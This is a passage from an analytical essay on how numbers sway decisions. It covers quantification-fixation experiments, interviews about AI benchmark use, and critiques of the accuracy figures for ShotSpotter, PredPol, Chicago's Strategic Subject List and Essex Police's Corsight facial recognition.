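Experiments can separate some of these explanations. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better in one respect. Everyone got the same information, but the researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which as words or a picture. In one experiment, people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of symbols, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to give more weight to numerical information "quantification fixation".

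Another experiment shows how far this changes people's choices. Participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. A key gave the exact probability each phrase stood for, such as 95% for "almost certain".

| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities | 27.9% |
| Neither quality | 32.7% |
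| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Putting only one of the two qualities into numbers changed people's choices. The first two rows do not differ significantly, so the effect did not come from numbers as such. A housing official who reads "94%" beside "may work less well for tenants who telephone" is in a similar position to the people in the third row. The first row suggests that putting a number on the caveat too would help.

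These results suggest that misunderstanding is not the whole explanation, since the effect remained even though people could consult the key. In an experiment where 602 American adults chose a charity, the effect was largest among those who felt most comfortable with numbers, but skill with numbers made no detectable difference to its size. The effect seems to arise partly because numbers are easy to compare. When participants chose between two public works projects, giving numbers for benefit instead of efficiency raised support for the more beneficial project from 75.0% to 84.1%. Replacing the numbers with awkward fractions of the same value, such as 51/68 for 75/100, lowered support from 78.4% to 72.7%. Training that makes officials more comfortable with scores might therefore make this problem worse.

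The information was the same in every condition, so the shift is hard to defend as a sensible use of an easily available signal. In a hiring game with real payments, participants earned 6% less when the number described the less useful of two skills. Chang and colleagues also looked for evidence that people take a number as a sign that something is important, and found none. They did not settle whether people find numbers more trustworthy, which is closer to what Porter had in mind.

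The participants were online workers, students and members of the public, who had no critics to answer or organisation to protect. The effect can therefore arise without distrust or ceremony, though either could add to it in a real agency. The experiments gave people figures that were relevant to the options in front of them, so they did not test whether people accept a figure from the wrong setting.

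### Evidence from people who use benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues come closer to real decisions. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks in research, product development or policy work, or had decided against using them. All of them used scores to compare models, but they differed over whether a better score was enough.

In research, a benchmark score was often enough. One team leader said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. That is close to what Meyer and Rowan describe, a number that people in a field require before they take work seriously. People in product and policy work wanted more, and many of them built their own tests or had people try the model. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Poor scores had more influence than good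 ones. An engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

We would expect that asymmetry from people who use an easily obtained signal sensibly. A test that nearly all good products pass is much better at ruling products out than at clearing them. In the example of the 100 products, passing the benchmark multiplies the odds that a product is good by 2.25, while failing it multiplies the odds that it is bad by six.

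Other remarks fit the sociologists' account better. One researcher uses the standard benchmarks because everyone else does, and a venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda. If developers advertise scores that practitioners like these would not rely on to launch a product, the scores serve one purpose in public and another inside the company, which is a kind of decoupling.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how often scores determine decisions. Hardy and colleagues marked 10 transcript passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing an influence and two as describing none. These counts are of passages rather than people or decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with the account of the developer who had never seen a benchmark decide a launch. The scientist who builds safety benchmarks gets nervous when people say that a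 benchmark shows a model is ready to launch, so some people evidently do say it. Hardy and colleagues also warn that interviewees may want to appear competent, and few people with that concern would volunteer that they had released a product because of one score.

### How to tell whether a number changed a decision

Nobody can observe what officials would have decided if the score had been different, and asking them is unreliable for the reason just given. Records from before and after the result arrived are better evidence.

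| Record | Suggests that the score changed the decision | Suggests that it decorated the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts and minutes | The recommendation changed after the result arrived | Officials had already agreed the contract or the launch date |
| The pass mark | Officials set it before the test and kept to it | Officials set or relaxed it once they knew the result |
| Systems that scored badly | Officials refused, delayed or restricted them | Officials approved them on other grounds |
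| The full list of tests | Unfavourable results reached the people deciding | Only the favourable results reached the file |
| Later corrections | A corrected score led officials to reopen the permission | The permission stood and officials cited something else |

No single row is conclusive. A recommendation may change because a budget arrived in the same week. Officials may also weigh a score honestly but reach the same decision they would have reached without it, because all the other evidence agrees. If a benchmark eliminated nine of ten suppliers at an earlier stage, the file on the tenth may not show that the benchmark mattered, so the records of rejected systems are worth keeping.

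When a rule covers many decisions, the results near the cut-off can help show whether the score affected them. Under the 1936 Act, a flood-control project with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.98 should have failed, while one with a ratio of 1.02 could go ahead. If approvals jump at 1 and the projects on either side are otherwise alike, the ratio affected the decisions. If many projects have ratios just above 1 and hardly any just below, it is more likely that engineers first chose the projects they wanted and then adjusted their estimates until those projects qualified.

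Meyer and Rowan proposed testing whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included economic projections. A researcher could adapt this experiment to scores by giving officials the same procurement file and varying whether it contains a score, how high the score is, how closely the test matches the proposed use, and whether a hostile committee will review the decision. If any score raises approvals by the same amount, Meyer and Rowan's account fits best. If officials rely on the score more when they expect hostile review, Porter's account fits better. Officials who treat the score as an easily obtained signal should discount it when the test matches the use poorly, and ask for better evidence when a mistake would be serious. Officials who ignore a poor match only until someone explains it have misunderstood the score, while those who still ignore it after the explanation have some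 other reason for relying on the score.

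## Counting the wrong thing: gunshot detectors and crime prediction

New York's police pay for ShotSpotter because they want to hear about shootings quickly, without sending officers to many places where nothing has happened. The score in their contract is a poor measure of either. The New York City Comptroller gives the formula in the 2024 audit:

score = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

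A published alert is any sound that the company's reviewers judged probable gunfire and passed to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors did not pick up. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed as another noise.

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed another 5. The first row below gives the actual result for that month, and the other rows show what would have changed it.

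| Manhattan, February 2022 | Alerts | Shootings overlooked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 105 | 30 | 78% |
| With 100 more false alarms | 205 | 30 | 87% |
| With 165 more false alarms | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| With 17 of the overlooked shootings recognised | 122 | 13 | 90% |

The company could therefore have reached its 90% target either by detecting more than half of the shootings it missed or by sending officers to 165 places where nobody had fired a gun.

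The formula also counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone confirms it, but counts a missed shooting as a failure only if the police confirm it. If one in five of the 105 alerts was a confirmed shooting, as in the auditors' citywide figures for July 2022, the system would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30, a detection rate of 41%. Manhattan's actual confirmation rate may have been different, but a detector can score 78% while missing most of the shootings police know about.

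Small changes in the reviewers' strictness can have large effects on the number of alerts. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) reports that in Chicago, over eleven months of 2021, reviewers at ShotSpotter's maker (called SoundThinking since 2023) rejected 648,332 sounds that the software had classified as gunfire and accepted 43,060. If they had accepted one in twenty of the rejected sounds, Chicago's police would have received 75% more alerts. Under New York's formula, that would have raised the score even if every extra alert was false. The audit does not accuse the company of doing this. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls "absolutely false" the claim that the company bears no contractual liability for false alerts, but the formula in the New York contract does not include false alerts.

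### What an unconfirmed alert is worth

In June 2023 New York's police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for example because someone had let off firecrackers. They could not tell what had caused the other 771. The positive predictive value for the month was therefore between 13%, if none of the 771 was a shooting, and 95%, if all of them were.

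The police told the auditors that an unconfirmed alert may still have been a shooting, and SoundThinking (2024) made the same argument in a letter to the Comptroller. Officers may find no casings because revolvers do not eject them, or because the shooter fired from a car or picked them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers who arrive at three in the morning often cannot get a shop's camera footage. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts and argued that an untrained listener could easily recognise gunshots in them.

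This is a good answer to anyone who treats the other 87% of alerts as false alarms, as Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, did in February 2025. His statement on the contract complained of "false positives" that sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". The Comptroller's office later wrote that ShotSpotter identified actual shootings only 13% of the time, which a reader could easily take to mean that it missed 87% of shootings. The audit supports neither reading, which shows that critics, like vendors, can misinterpret a number.

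The police reply is much weaker evidence that the alerts were right. The company chose the recordings, so they show that some unconfirmed alerts were real but not how many. A better estimate would start from how often officers find evidence when a shooting has happened. If they find it 40% of the time, 122 confirmations imply about 305 real shootings, or a third of the alerts. If all 893 alerts that police did not reject were real, officers found evidence at only one shooting in seven. That seems low, given that they arrived within four minutes of an alert on average and that a single emergency call was enough to confirm it. But nobody knows the true rate, and the police do not record whether detectives later confirm an alert that patrol officers could not.

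One way to find out would be to have independent listeners judge a random sample of the 771 recordings, mixed with known gunfire and known fireworks, without telling them which was which. A controlled test would be better still, because the testers know what made each noise. Max describes a test in Virginia of a rival system called SECURES, in which agencies independent of the developer fired guns and set off fireworks, so they could measure false alarms. It would also help to know how often the police confirm emergency calls about outdoor gunfire (723 in June 2023), since casings and witnesses are just as hard to find after a call.

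Other figures in the audit bear more directly on whether to keep the system. For 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, nobody had called 911. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a call, though this leaves out the time people take to make the call. But officers also spent about 427 hours in the month on alerts that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded, or twice that if they went in pairs. A city might reasonably decide either way on these figures, but the 90% is not a sensible basis for the decision, because it would be the same if someone had called 911 about every confirmed shooting.

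Nine years of police data show that June 2023 was not unusual. Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* describes an analysis of the data by Brooklyn Defenders, an organisation of public defence lawyers, which found that police had confirmed 16.57% of more than 75,000 alerts. In Chittum's *ShotSpotter Fires Back*, a SoundThinking executive replied with a murder case in which an alert in May 2021 brought police to a man who had been shot dead. A court later sentenced the killer to 22 years. The case shows that an alert can matter a great deal, but it is consistent with either side's estimate of how many alerts are false.

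### Where the company's 97% comes from

In 2017 ShotSpotter guaranteed its customers 80% accuracy. According to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy* (2017), Paul Greene, a forensic analyst at the company, testified in an attempted murder trial that the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, had put the guarantee together. "We need to give them a number," Greene said of the customers. Ralph Clark, the chief executive, called the 80% a subscription warranty and said that the system usually did far better. There is nothing improper in offering such a warranty, but buyers go wrong if they treat it as a measurement of the system's accuracy.

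ShotSpotter (2021) says its measured accuracy figure, 97%, rests on customers "reporting back". The most detailed account of the figure is in Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned. When a police department reports a possible error, the company reviews the incident and decides whether an error occurred. Edgeworth compared the number of errors the company confirmed with the number of alerts. An alert therefore counts as correct if officers find nothing at the address and nobody tells the company. For 2022, Edgeworth found 270,367 alerts, an accuracy of 97.63%, and false alerts in 0.36% of cases.

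Some customers might rarely report errors, so in the earlier edition, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics recalculated accuracy without the tenth of customers who reported least. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so those customers were barely raising the average. This check cannot detect underreporting by nearly all customers, however, and there are signs of it. According to Max, ShotSpotter produced 27 notices when subpoenaed for every one in which Chicago's authorities had told it to reclassify an alert in 2020. Over 17 months that included 2020, Chicago's officers found no evidence of a gun crime after 37,274 alerts. If only 1% of those alerts were false, the police should have reported about 370 errors.

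A more direct comparison comes from New York, where police judged 47 alerts unfounded in June 2023. That was 5% of the total, about 14 times Edgeworth's rate. One month in one city may be unusual, especially with the fireworks of early July approaching. But the comparison counts only alerts that the police rejected, so it does not depend on how anyone treats the 771 doubtful ones.

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), who are software specialists, argue in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* that customers' error reports cannot replace testing. The company had done some testing. Max, who runs the forensic science division of the Cook County public defender's office in Chicago, describes a live-fire trial in open car parks and playing fields on a quiet autumn night, with microphones unusually close together. The trial measured missed shots but not false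 alarms. Max's office represents people whom this evidence may help to convict.

The wording had changed again by February 2025, when SoundThinking (2025) announced New York's renewal and said that its contract required "a 90% accuracy rate" and that it had averaged 94% in 2024. In ordinary English, 94% accuracy means that a detector is right 94% of the time. A city councillor could hardly guess that the contract's formula counts every alert as right.

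### Chicago's nine per cent

Another widely quoted number comes from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and leaving those out raises the share to 10.9%. Matthews and colleagues write that police found no evidence after 45,620 alerts, but that figure includes the 8,346 with no recorded outcome.

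Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general in charge, said that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". That measure is defensible for a city deciding whether to keep paying for the detectors, and it avoids having to establish what made each noise. The same report found officers citing the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down people there. A false alarm can therefore do harm long after police have responded to it, and neither New York's formula nor the 97% figure measures that harm.

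SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, with a time, a place and a recording. This is circular, because it answers doubts about whether alerts are correct by assuming that they are. Its stronger reply is that, by the company's own comparison with the city's emergency records, ShotSpotter alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did in the same period. If the city confirmed even half that number, it would be a better argument for the contract than any accuracy rate.

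### Predicting where crime will happen

A correct result is even harder to define for crime prediction. PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold police departments daily lists of boxes about 500 feet across where its software predicted crime during a given shift. Its method, adapted from the study of earthquakes, assumed that each crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby.

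The best-known validation is *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* by Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), some of whom had a financial interest in PredPol. They compared the algorithm's boxes with those chosen by police forces' own crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime. The researchers also estimated that patrols in them reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by the analysts had no significant effect. The first result is relative to those particular analysts, so even twice as much crime may still be little. The second is much closer to what a police chief needs to know, but it depends on officers going to the boxes and staying there.

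When the inspector general for the Los Angeles police reviewed the department's data-driven programmes in 2019, the records of officers' time in the predicted areas were too unreliable to show what effect PredPol had on crime. The department had been using PredPol for about eight years.

In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, measured how often predicted crimes occurred. Most departments had no usable records of where officers had patrolled, so a prediction that seemed to fail might have been correct if a patrol had deterred the crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, did have records, and its police had bought the software but hardly used it. The Markup removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, which left 23,631 from February to December 2018. Fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift.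 The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary, even though the reporters had enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to make matches easier. Including the patrolled boxes made no significant difference.

These rates are so low largely because the software made far more predictions than there were crimes to predict. It made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if each of those crimes had fallen in exactly one predicted box, the success rate would have been 1.4%.

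The Markup's judgment that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so boxes placed at random would have matched roughly three of the 139 reported robberies and assaults. The software's boxes matched 20. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about four and the software's matched eight, a difference that could be luck.

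Beating random guessing is a low standard, though, because any experienced officer can do it. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so a fixed list of high-crime blocks might do as well as the software at no cost. Ana Lalley, a police chief in Illinois whose department used the software and later dropped it, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves.

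A low hit rate doesn't show whether the software was useful, either. Plainfield's officers would have had to visit about 180 boxes for each one that matched a robbery or assault. At 20 minutes a visit, the average in the city's patrol records, that is 60 hours. Some departments would think this worthwhile if the officers' presence reliably prevented the attack, but the time would be wasted if the robber walked round the corner instead. Plainfield's data can't show which would have happened, because its police did not follow the predictions. The data also include only reported crimes, and in a 2019 national survey only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police.

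### Predicting who will be involved

Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in shootings, rather than where crime would occur. Their Strategic Subject List, which began as a pilot in 2013, ranked residents by this risk. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that, according to the department, more than 70% of the people shot in the city that year were on the list. This percentage is the list's sensitivity, the share of victims it included, and a department can raise it by listing more people. Data that the city later released contained scores for nearly 400,000 people. If 3,000 people on a list of that size were shot in a year, more than 99% of those listed would not have been shot.

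*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the original pilot, which named 426 people. Those on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. If so, counting arrests as successful predictions would have made the list look more accurate the more police relied on it.

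### How a ranking became "90% accurate"

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Rotaru, Huang and colleagues presented a model that forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead, in areas about 1,000 feet across. They reported an area under the curve of about 90%, which means that if we pick one case at random where a crime occurred and another where none did, the model gives the higher risk to the first about nine times in ten. The University of Chicago announced that the model predicted crimes with about 90% accuracy, and *New Scientist* made the same claim in a headline.

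The two are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Suppose a crime occurs in 20 of 1,000 areas. A model with an area under the curve of 90% might, at one threshold, flag 16 of the 20 and also 167 of the other 980. Its accuracy would be 83%, but only 9% of its warnings would be right. A different threshold would change both of these figures but not the area under the curve.

The researchers mainly wanted to use the model to study bias in how police respond to crime in rich and poor districts, and Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the senior author, warned against using it to send officers into neighbourhoods. The reinterpretation came from ordinary publicity, and nobody involved was selling anything, but it produced the kind of number that a police department might quote when buying a similar product.

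### Which contracts ended

New York's auditors advised the police not to renew ShotSpotter without a fuller evaluation. The police answered that an evaluation before the renewal date was not feasible and that doing without the system might endanger the public. In February 2025, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, less than two weeks after the Comptroller's office had sent the contract back on procedural grounds. The police were still using the system when they updated their policy on it in NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026).

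Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). A month earlier, the University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026) had assessed the system in Detroit against three benefits the company advertises, including faster responses and more evidence, and concluded that it delivered none of them.

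Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*. The shutdown came three years after the inspector general's report and followed the election of a mayor who had campaigned on ending the contract. Lavezzorio's *Denver police letting ShotSpotter contract expire after more than a decade* (2026) reports that Denver's police decided to let their ShotSpotter contract expire in August 2026, after more than a decade.

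Most of the crime prediction programmes have ended. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, a year after the inspector general's review, but the police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. Chicago's police retired their list in November 2019, and two months later the city's inspector general published a critique of the list's unreliable scores. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product, but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction model's source code. Plainfield's results therefore do not apply to the replacement, which needs its own test.

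Phoenix uses a rival gunshot detector called FireFLY, and in December 2026 its council voted eight to one to spend up to $6.1 million on five more years. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 review which found that gunshot detection had not consistently reduced crime, though the research mostly concerned other systems. Phoenix's police relied on response times, a measure closer to their purpose than an accuracy rate. In an internal evaluation, response times in the covered areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. Crime fell there too, but the commander responsible conceded that too many other things had changed to credit the sensors. A 2021 Arizona State University study had given FireFLY "preliminary support" and recommended a more rigorous evaluation.

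Cities with similar figures have made opposite decisions. San Antonio gave up ShotSpotter in 2017 after its police found no evidence of a shooting at about 80% of alerts, by Max's account, and identified five shooting victims the system had missed. New York's police did not confirm a shooting at 87% of their alerts in June 2023, but renewed their contract. The two departments may have searched or counted differently. They may also have disagreed about how many wasted trips are justified to find one more shooting victim. That question falls under the sufficiency premise and would remain in dispute even if both cities measured the right thing.

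## Scores from a different system or setting: police facial recognition

Testers can measure live facial recognition more fully than gunshot detection, because they can hire people to walk past the cameras and so know who was there. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find, and alerts an officer when the likeness exceeds a threshold. Its identification rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people on the watchlist whom it recognises when they pass the cameras, and its false alert rate is the share of everyone else whom it mistakes for one of them. Both rates depend on the algorithm, the threshold and the cameras. Essex Police, a force to the east of London, has published enough documents to show how changes in these affect the system premise.

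### Results from another company's algorithm

Essex Police began regular deployments of facial recognition in August 2024, using an algorithm from the Israeli firm Corsight. In an early equality impact assessment, which considers whether a public body's policy might discriminate, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", because false alerts at that level were equitable across demographic groups. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced this figure to tests of a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

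A likeness score of 0.6 means different things in different algorithms, because each has its own scale. The force's later *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) acknowledges that a threshold is "bespoke to the specific software". Regulators clear some medical devices because they resemble an earlier product, but Essex had not even argued that the two algorithms were alike.

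In practice the force used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100. This looked cautious because the force's own acceptance test in July 2024, which included police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, had produced no false alerts at 45. But a small test can easily produce no false alerts. National police guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit takes about 3,000 passes without a false alert.

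The early assessment also repeated the supplier's claim that NIST had found a "bias differential" of 0.0006 in Corsight's algorithm, the lowest of any it had tested. Computer Weekly's reporters could not find support for this in NIST's published data, where NIST measures the differential as the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's. Corsight's ratio was 113. At least 21 algorithms had lower ratios, and the lowest was 5.

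Ashby and colleagues later explained that the 0.0006 is the difference between a false match rate of 0.0011 for Black women and one of 0.0005 for White women, the highest and lowest of four groups. The difference between two very small rates is always small, even when one is more than double the other. NIST's published ratio also covers many more groups, by region, age and sex.

Nor did these rates describe the job Essex wanted done. NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that they came from one-to-one matching, in which software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A street camera compares each face with the whole watchlist. If the software simply made 2,000 comparisons, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false match, it would produce about two false matches for every passer-by. A live system therefore has to run at a much stricter setting than the one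 at which the supplier compared the groups. (Some developers search in other ways, as a NIST scientist pointed out, so the multiplication is only a guide.)

Corsight called the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts were wrong. Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. In January 2025, five months into regular use, the force had confirmed that it had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing of its own. The Court of Appeal had ruled in 2020, in a case against South Wales Police, that forces must take reasonable steps to find out whether such a system might discriminate. Essex then commissioned two independent studies.

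### A year of use and a pause

By 26 August 2025 Essex had carried out 76 deployments. According to Ashby and colleagues, the cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 positive alerts and four false ones, and police had made 120 arrests.

The first false alert, in October 2024, led officers to approach the wrong person in Southend. The force found that someone had loaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. It then replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, and the software picked out four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist and whom it had missed at the deployment's threshold of 55. Officers discovered the false alert by speaking to the person, but the force would not have known about the missed matches without the replay.

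The other three false alerts came within nine days in August 2025. One again involved a very poor photograph. Another had a likeness score of 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a large side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so no plausible threshold would have prevented it.

Essex Police has given two explanations for pausing live facial recognition. Ashby and colleagues write that the force paused on 26 August to investigate the false alerts, but they also list the pause among its responses to a Cambridge study that had found possible bias. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a document from May 2026, mentions only the study. Both explanations may be true, since the Cambridge research ran from January to June 2025, before the pause. Either way, unfavourable results contributed to a halt of more than seven months, a larger effect than the gunshot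 audit had in New York.

During the pause, the force raised the minimum face size the software would accept, both from the cameras and on the watchlist. Corsight also changed the algorithm to reduce the bias that Cambridge had found. These changes were sensible, but the system Essex switched back on in April 2026 was no longer the one Cambridge had tested. The May 2026 document does not give the version number of the software now in use, so readers cannot match it to either test.

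### Two tests at the same threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, replayed old recordings through Corsight's software. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent actors past Essex Police's vans in Chelmsford. The table draws on the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). For the Cambridge study, it draws on Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* and the force's assessment.

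| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Footage from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Participants | 401 actors, extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Identified at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Black compared with White participants | 90.8% and 87.6%, not significant | About 10 points higher, significant |

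The threshold cannot explain why one study found 89% and the other 51%, because both figures are for a threshold of 55. Even at a threshold of 63, the laboratory's rate was 83%. The length of the watchlist also explains little of the difference, since it mainly affects false alerts.

The cameras and the conditions are more likely causes. The laboratory's footage came from bright, sunny days. Staff asked participants to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones, and photographed them for the watchlist the same day. Even so, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day in Piccadilly Circus. Chelmsford in February probably had poorer light, and people in winter clothes may show less of their faces. The Cambridge result also reflected any weakness in the force's cameras and settings, some of which the supplier later changed. A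 tester could separate these causes by running the Chelmsford recordings through the laboratory's procedure.

The 89% is therefore the algorithm's score with good footage, and the 51% is the score of the system Essex had installed in its vans. An Essex police chief trying to find out how many wanted people the vans were missing should have given more weight to the 51%, though it may be out of date after the repairs.

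The two studies' results on ethnicity differ less than they first appear to. In both, the software recognised Black participants more often than White ones. The laboratory's largest gap was between Black men (94.3%) and White men (86.5%), but a test across all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a 15% chance of differences that large arising by luck. By the laboratory's standard errors, the rates for Black and White men are about three standard errors apart, which would normally count as significant. But comparing only the two extremes, chosen after the results were known, overstates the evidence. More Black participants also happened to attend on the day with the best recognition rate. Still, the laboratory's result is far from showing that no difference exists.

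Sample size and method could account for the rest. The laboratory averaged each person's walks before comparing groups, so its sample was 401 people. The Cambridge study had fewer people but 2,251 observations, and an analysis that treats repeated walks as separate evidence is more likely to find a statistically significant difference. The gap between groups could also be larger in Chelmsford because the system there recognised a smaller share of people, whereas a system that recognises nearly everyone cannot recognise one group much more often than another.

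For people who are not on a watchlist, false alerts matter more. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs in its test, far more than any force uses, to produce enough errors to study.

| Threshold | False alert rate, Black | Asian | White | People with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% | 27 |
| 50 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 10 |
| 55 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 3 |
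| 60 | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1 |

The order of the groups hardly changes from row to row, but the number of people falls. The differences were statistically significant at 50 and below but not at 55, where there were only seven false alerts, which the laboratory called too few to reveal a difference. One Black woman appears to have triggered five of the seven. The average for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, which is the rate that would result if one woman set off an alert on five of her ten walks and the others set off none. The laboratory classed the algorithm as "equitable" at 55, but someone who reads only that word might think the groups had equal error rates.

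### How the force read the results

Essex Police reports in the May 2026 document that both studies showed the algorithm performing "at a high level". The document gives neither study's identification rate, so the public cannot learn from it that the software failed to recognise the actors in the Cambridge study about half the time. It also reports that both studies found the software better at identifying Black men, and that this difference was significant in the Cambridge study.

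The force also writes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is too strong. Four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black participants accounted for 23.8% of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers' view that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" and was "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the six errors were independent, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 3% of the time. The force could accurately have written that neither study found conclusive evidence.

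To choose a threshold, Essex asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, to interpret the laboratory's results. Taylor advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55, where the system would miss more offenders. A threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, a trade-off Taylor thought was not necessarily worthwhile. The Cambridge researchers had suggested going below 55, but the force kept 55, which it had used from the start.

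The 0.23% appears to come from the test with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Essex's watchlists are about one-eightieth as long, and false alerts fall roughly in proportion. In a typical deployment of 16,000 faces, moving to 51 would therefore add about half a false alert, not the 37 calculated from the quoted figure. But only eight or nine watchlisted people might walk past in that time, so the move would add only about 0.15 correct identifications. Taylor's advice therefore still looks reasonable, even though the figure quoted to support it applies to a much longer watchlist.

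Essex also bases its confidence that 55 is equitable on a review of its past deployments, which found no disparity after alerts, interventions or arrests. That review can't detect the bias that Cambridge found, because nobody records the watchlisted people whom the cameras miss. The force also doesn't routinely collect the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't compare it with the ethnic make-up of the people the system found.

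Essex Police says on its website that the chance of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", which it equates to fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure is the laboratory's result for 180,000 photographs, and the one in 57,000 figure is its estimate for 1,800. The force also says there that poor-quality images caused all four of its false alerts, but its own equality assessment describes two of the photographs as adequate or better.

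### No false matches in 353,000 faces

In July 2026 Corsight announced the results of 22 deployments since the restart. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false matches. The same article quotes the laboratory's false alert rate of one in 5,700, an estimate for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs. At that rate, about 62 false alerts would be expected. For a watchlist of 1,800, the laboratory's estimate is one in 57,000, or about six false alerts.

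The force's log lists 16 deployments up to June 2026. Their watchlists held between 1,872 and 2,645 photographs, with an average of 2,233. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) gives the threshold as 55. With those settings, the laboratory's rate would produce about eight false alerts. If eight were the true average, 22 deployments with no false alerts would be very unlikely.

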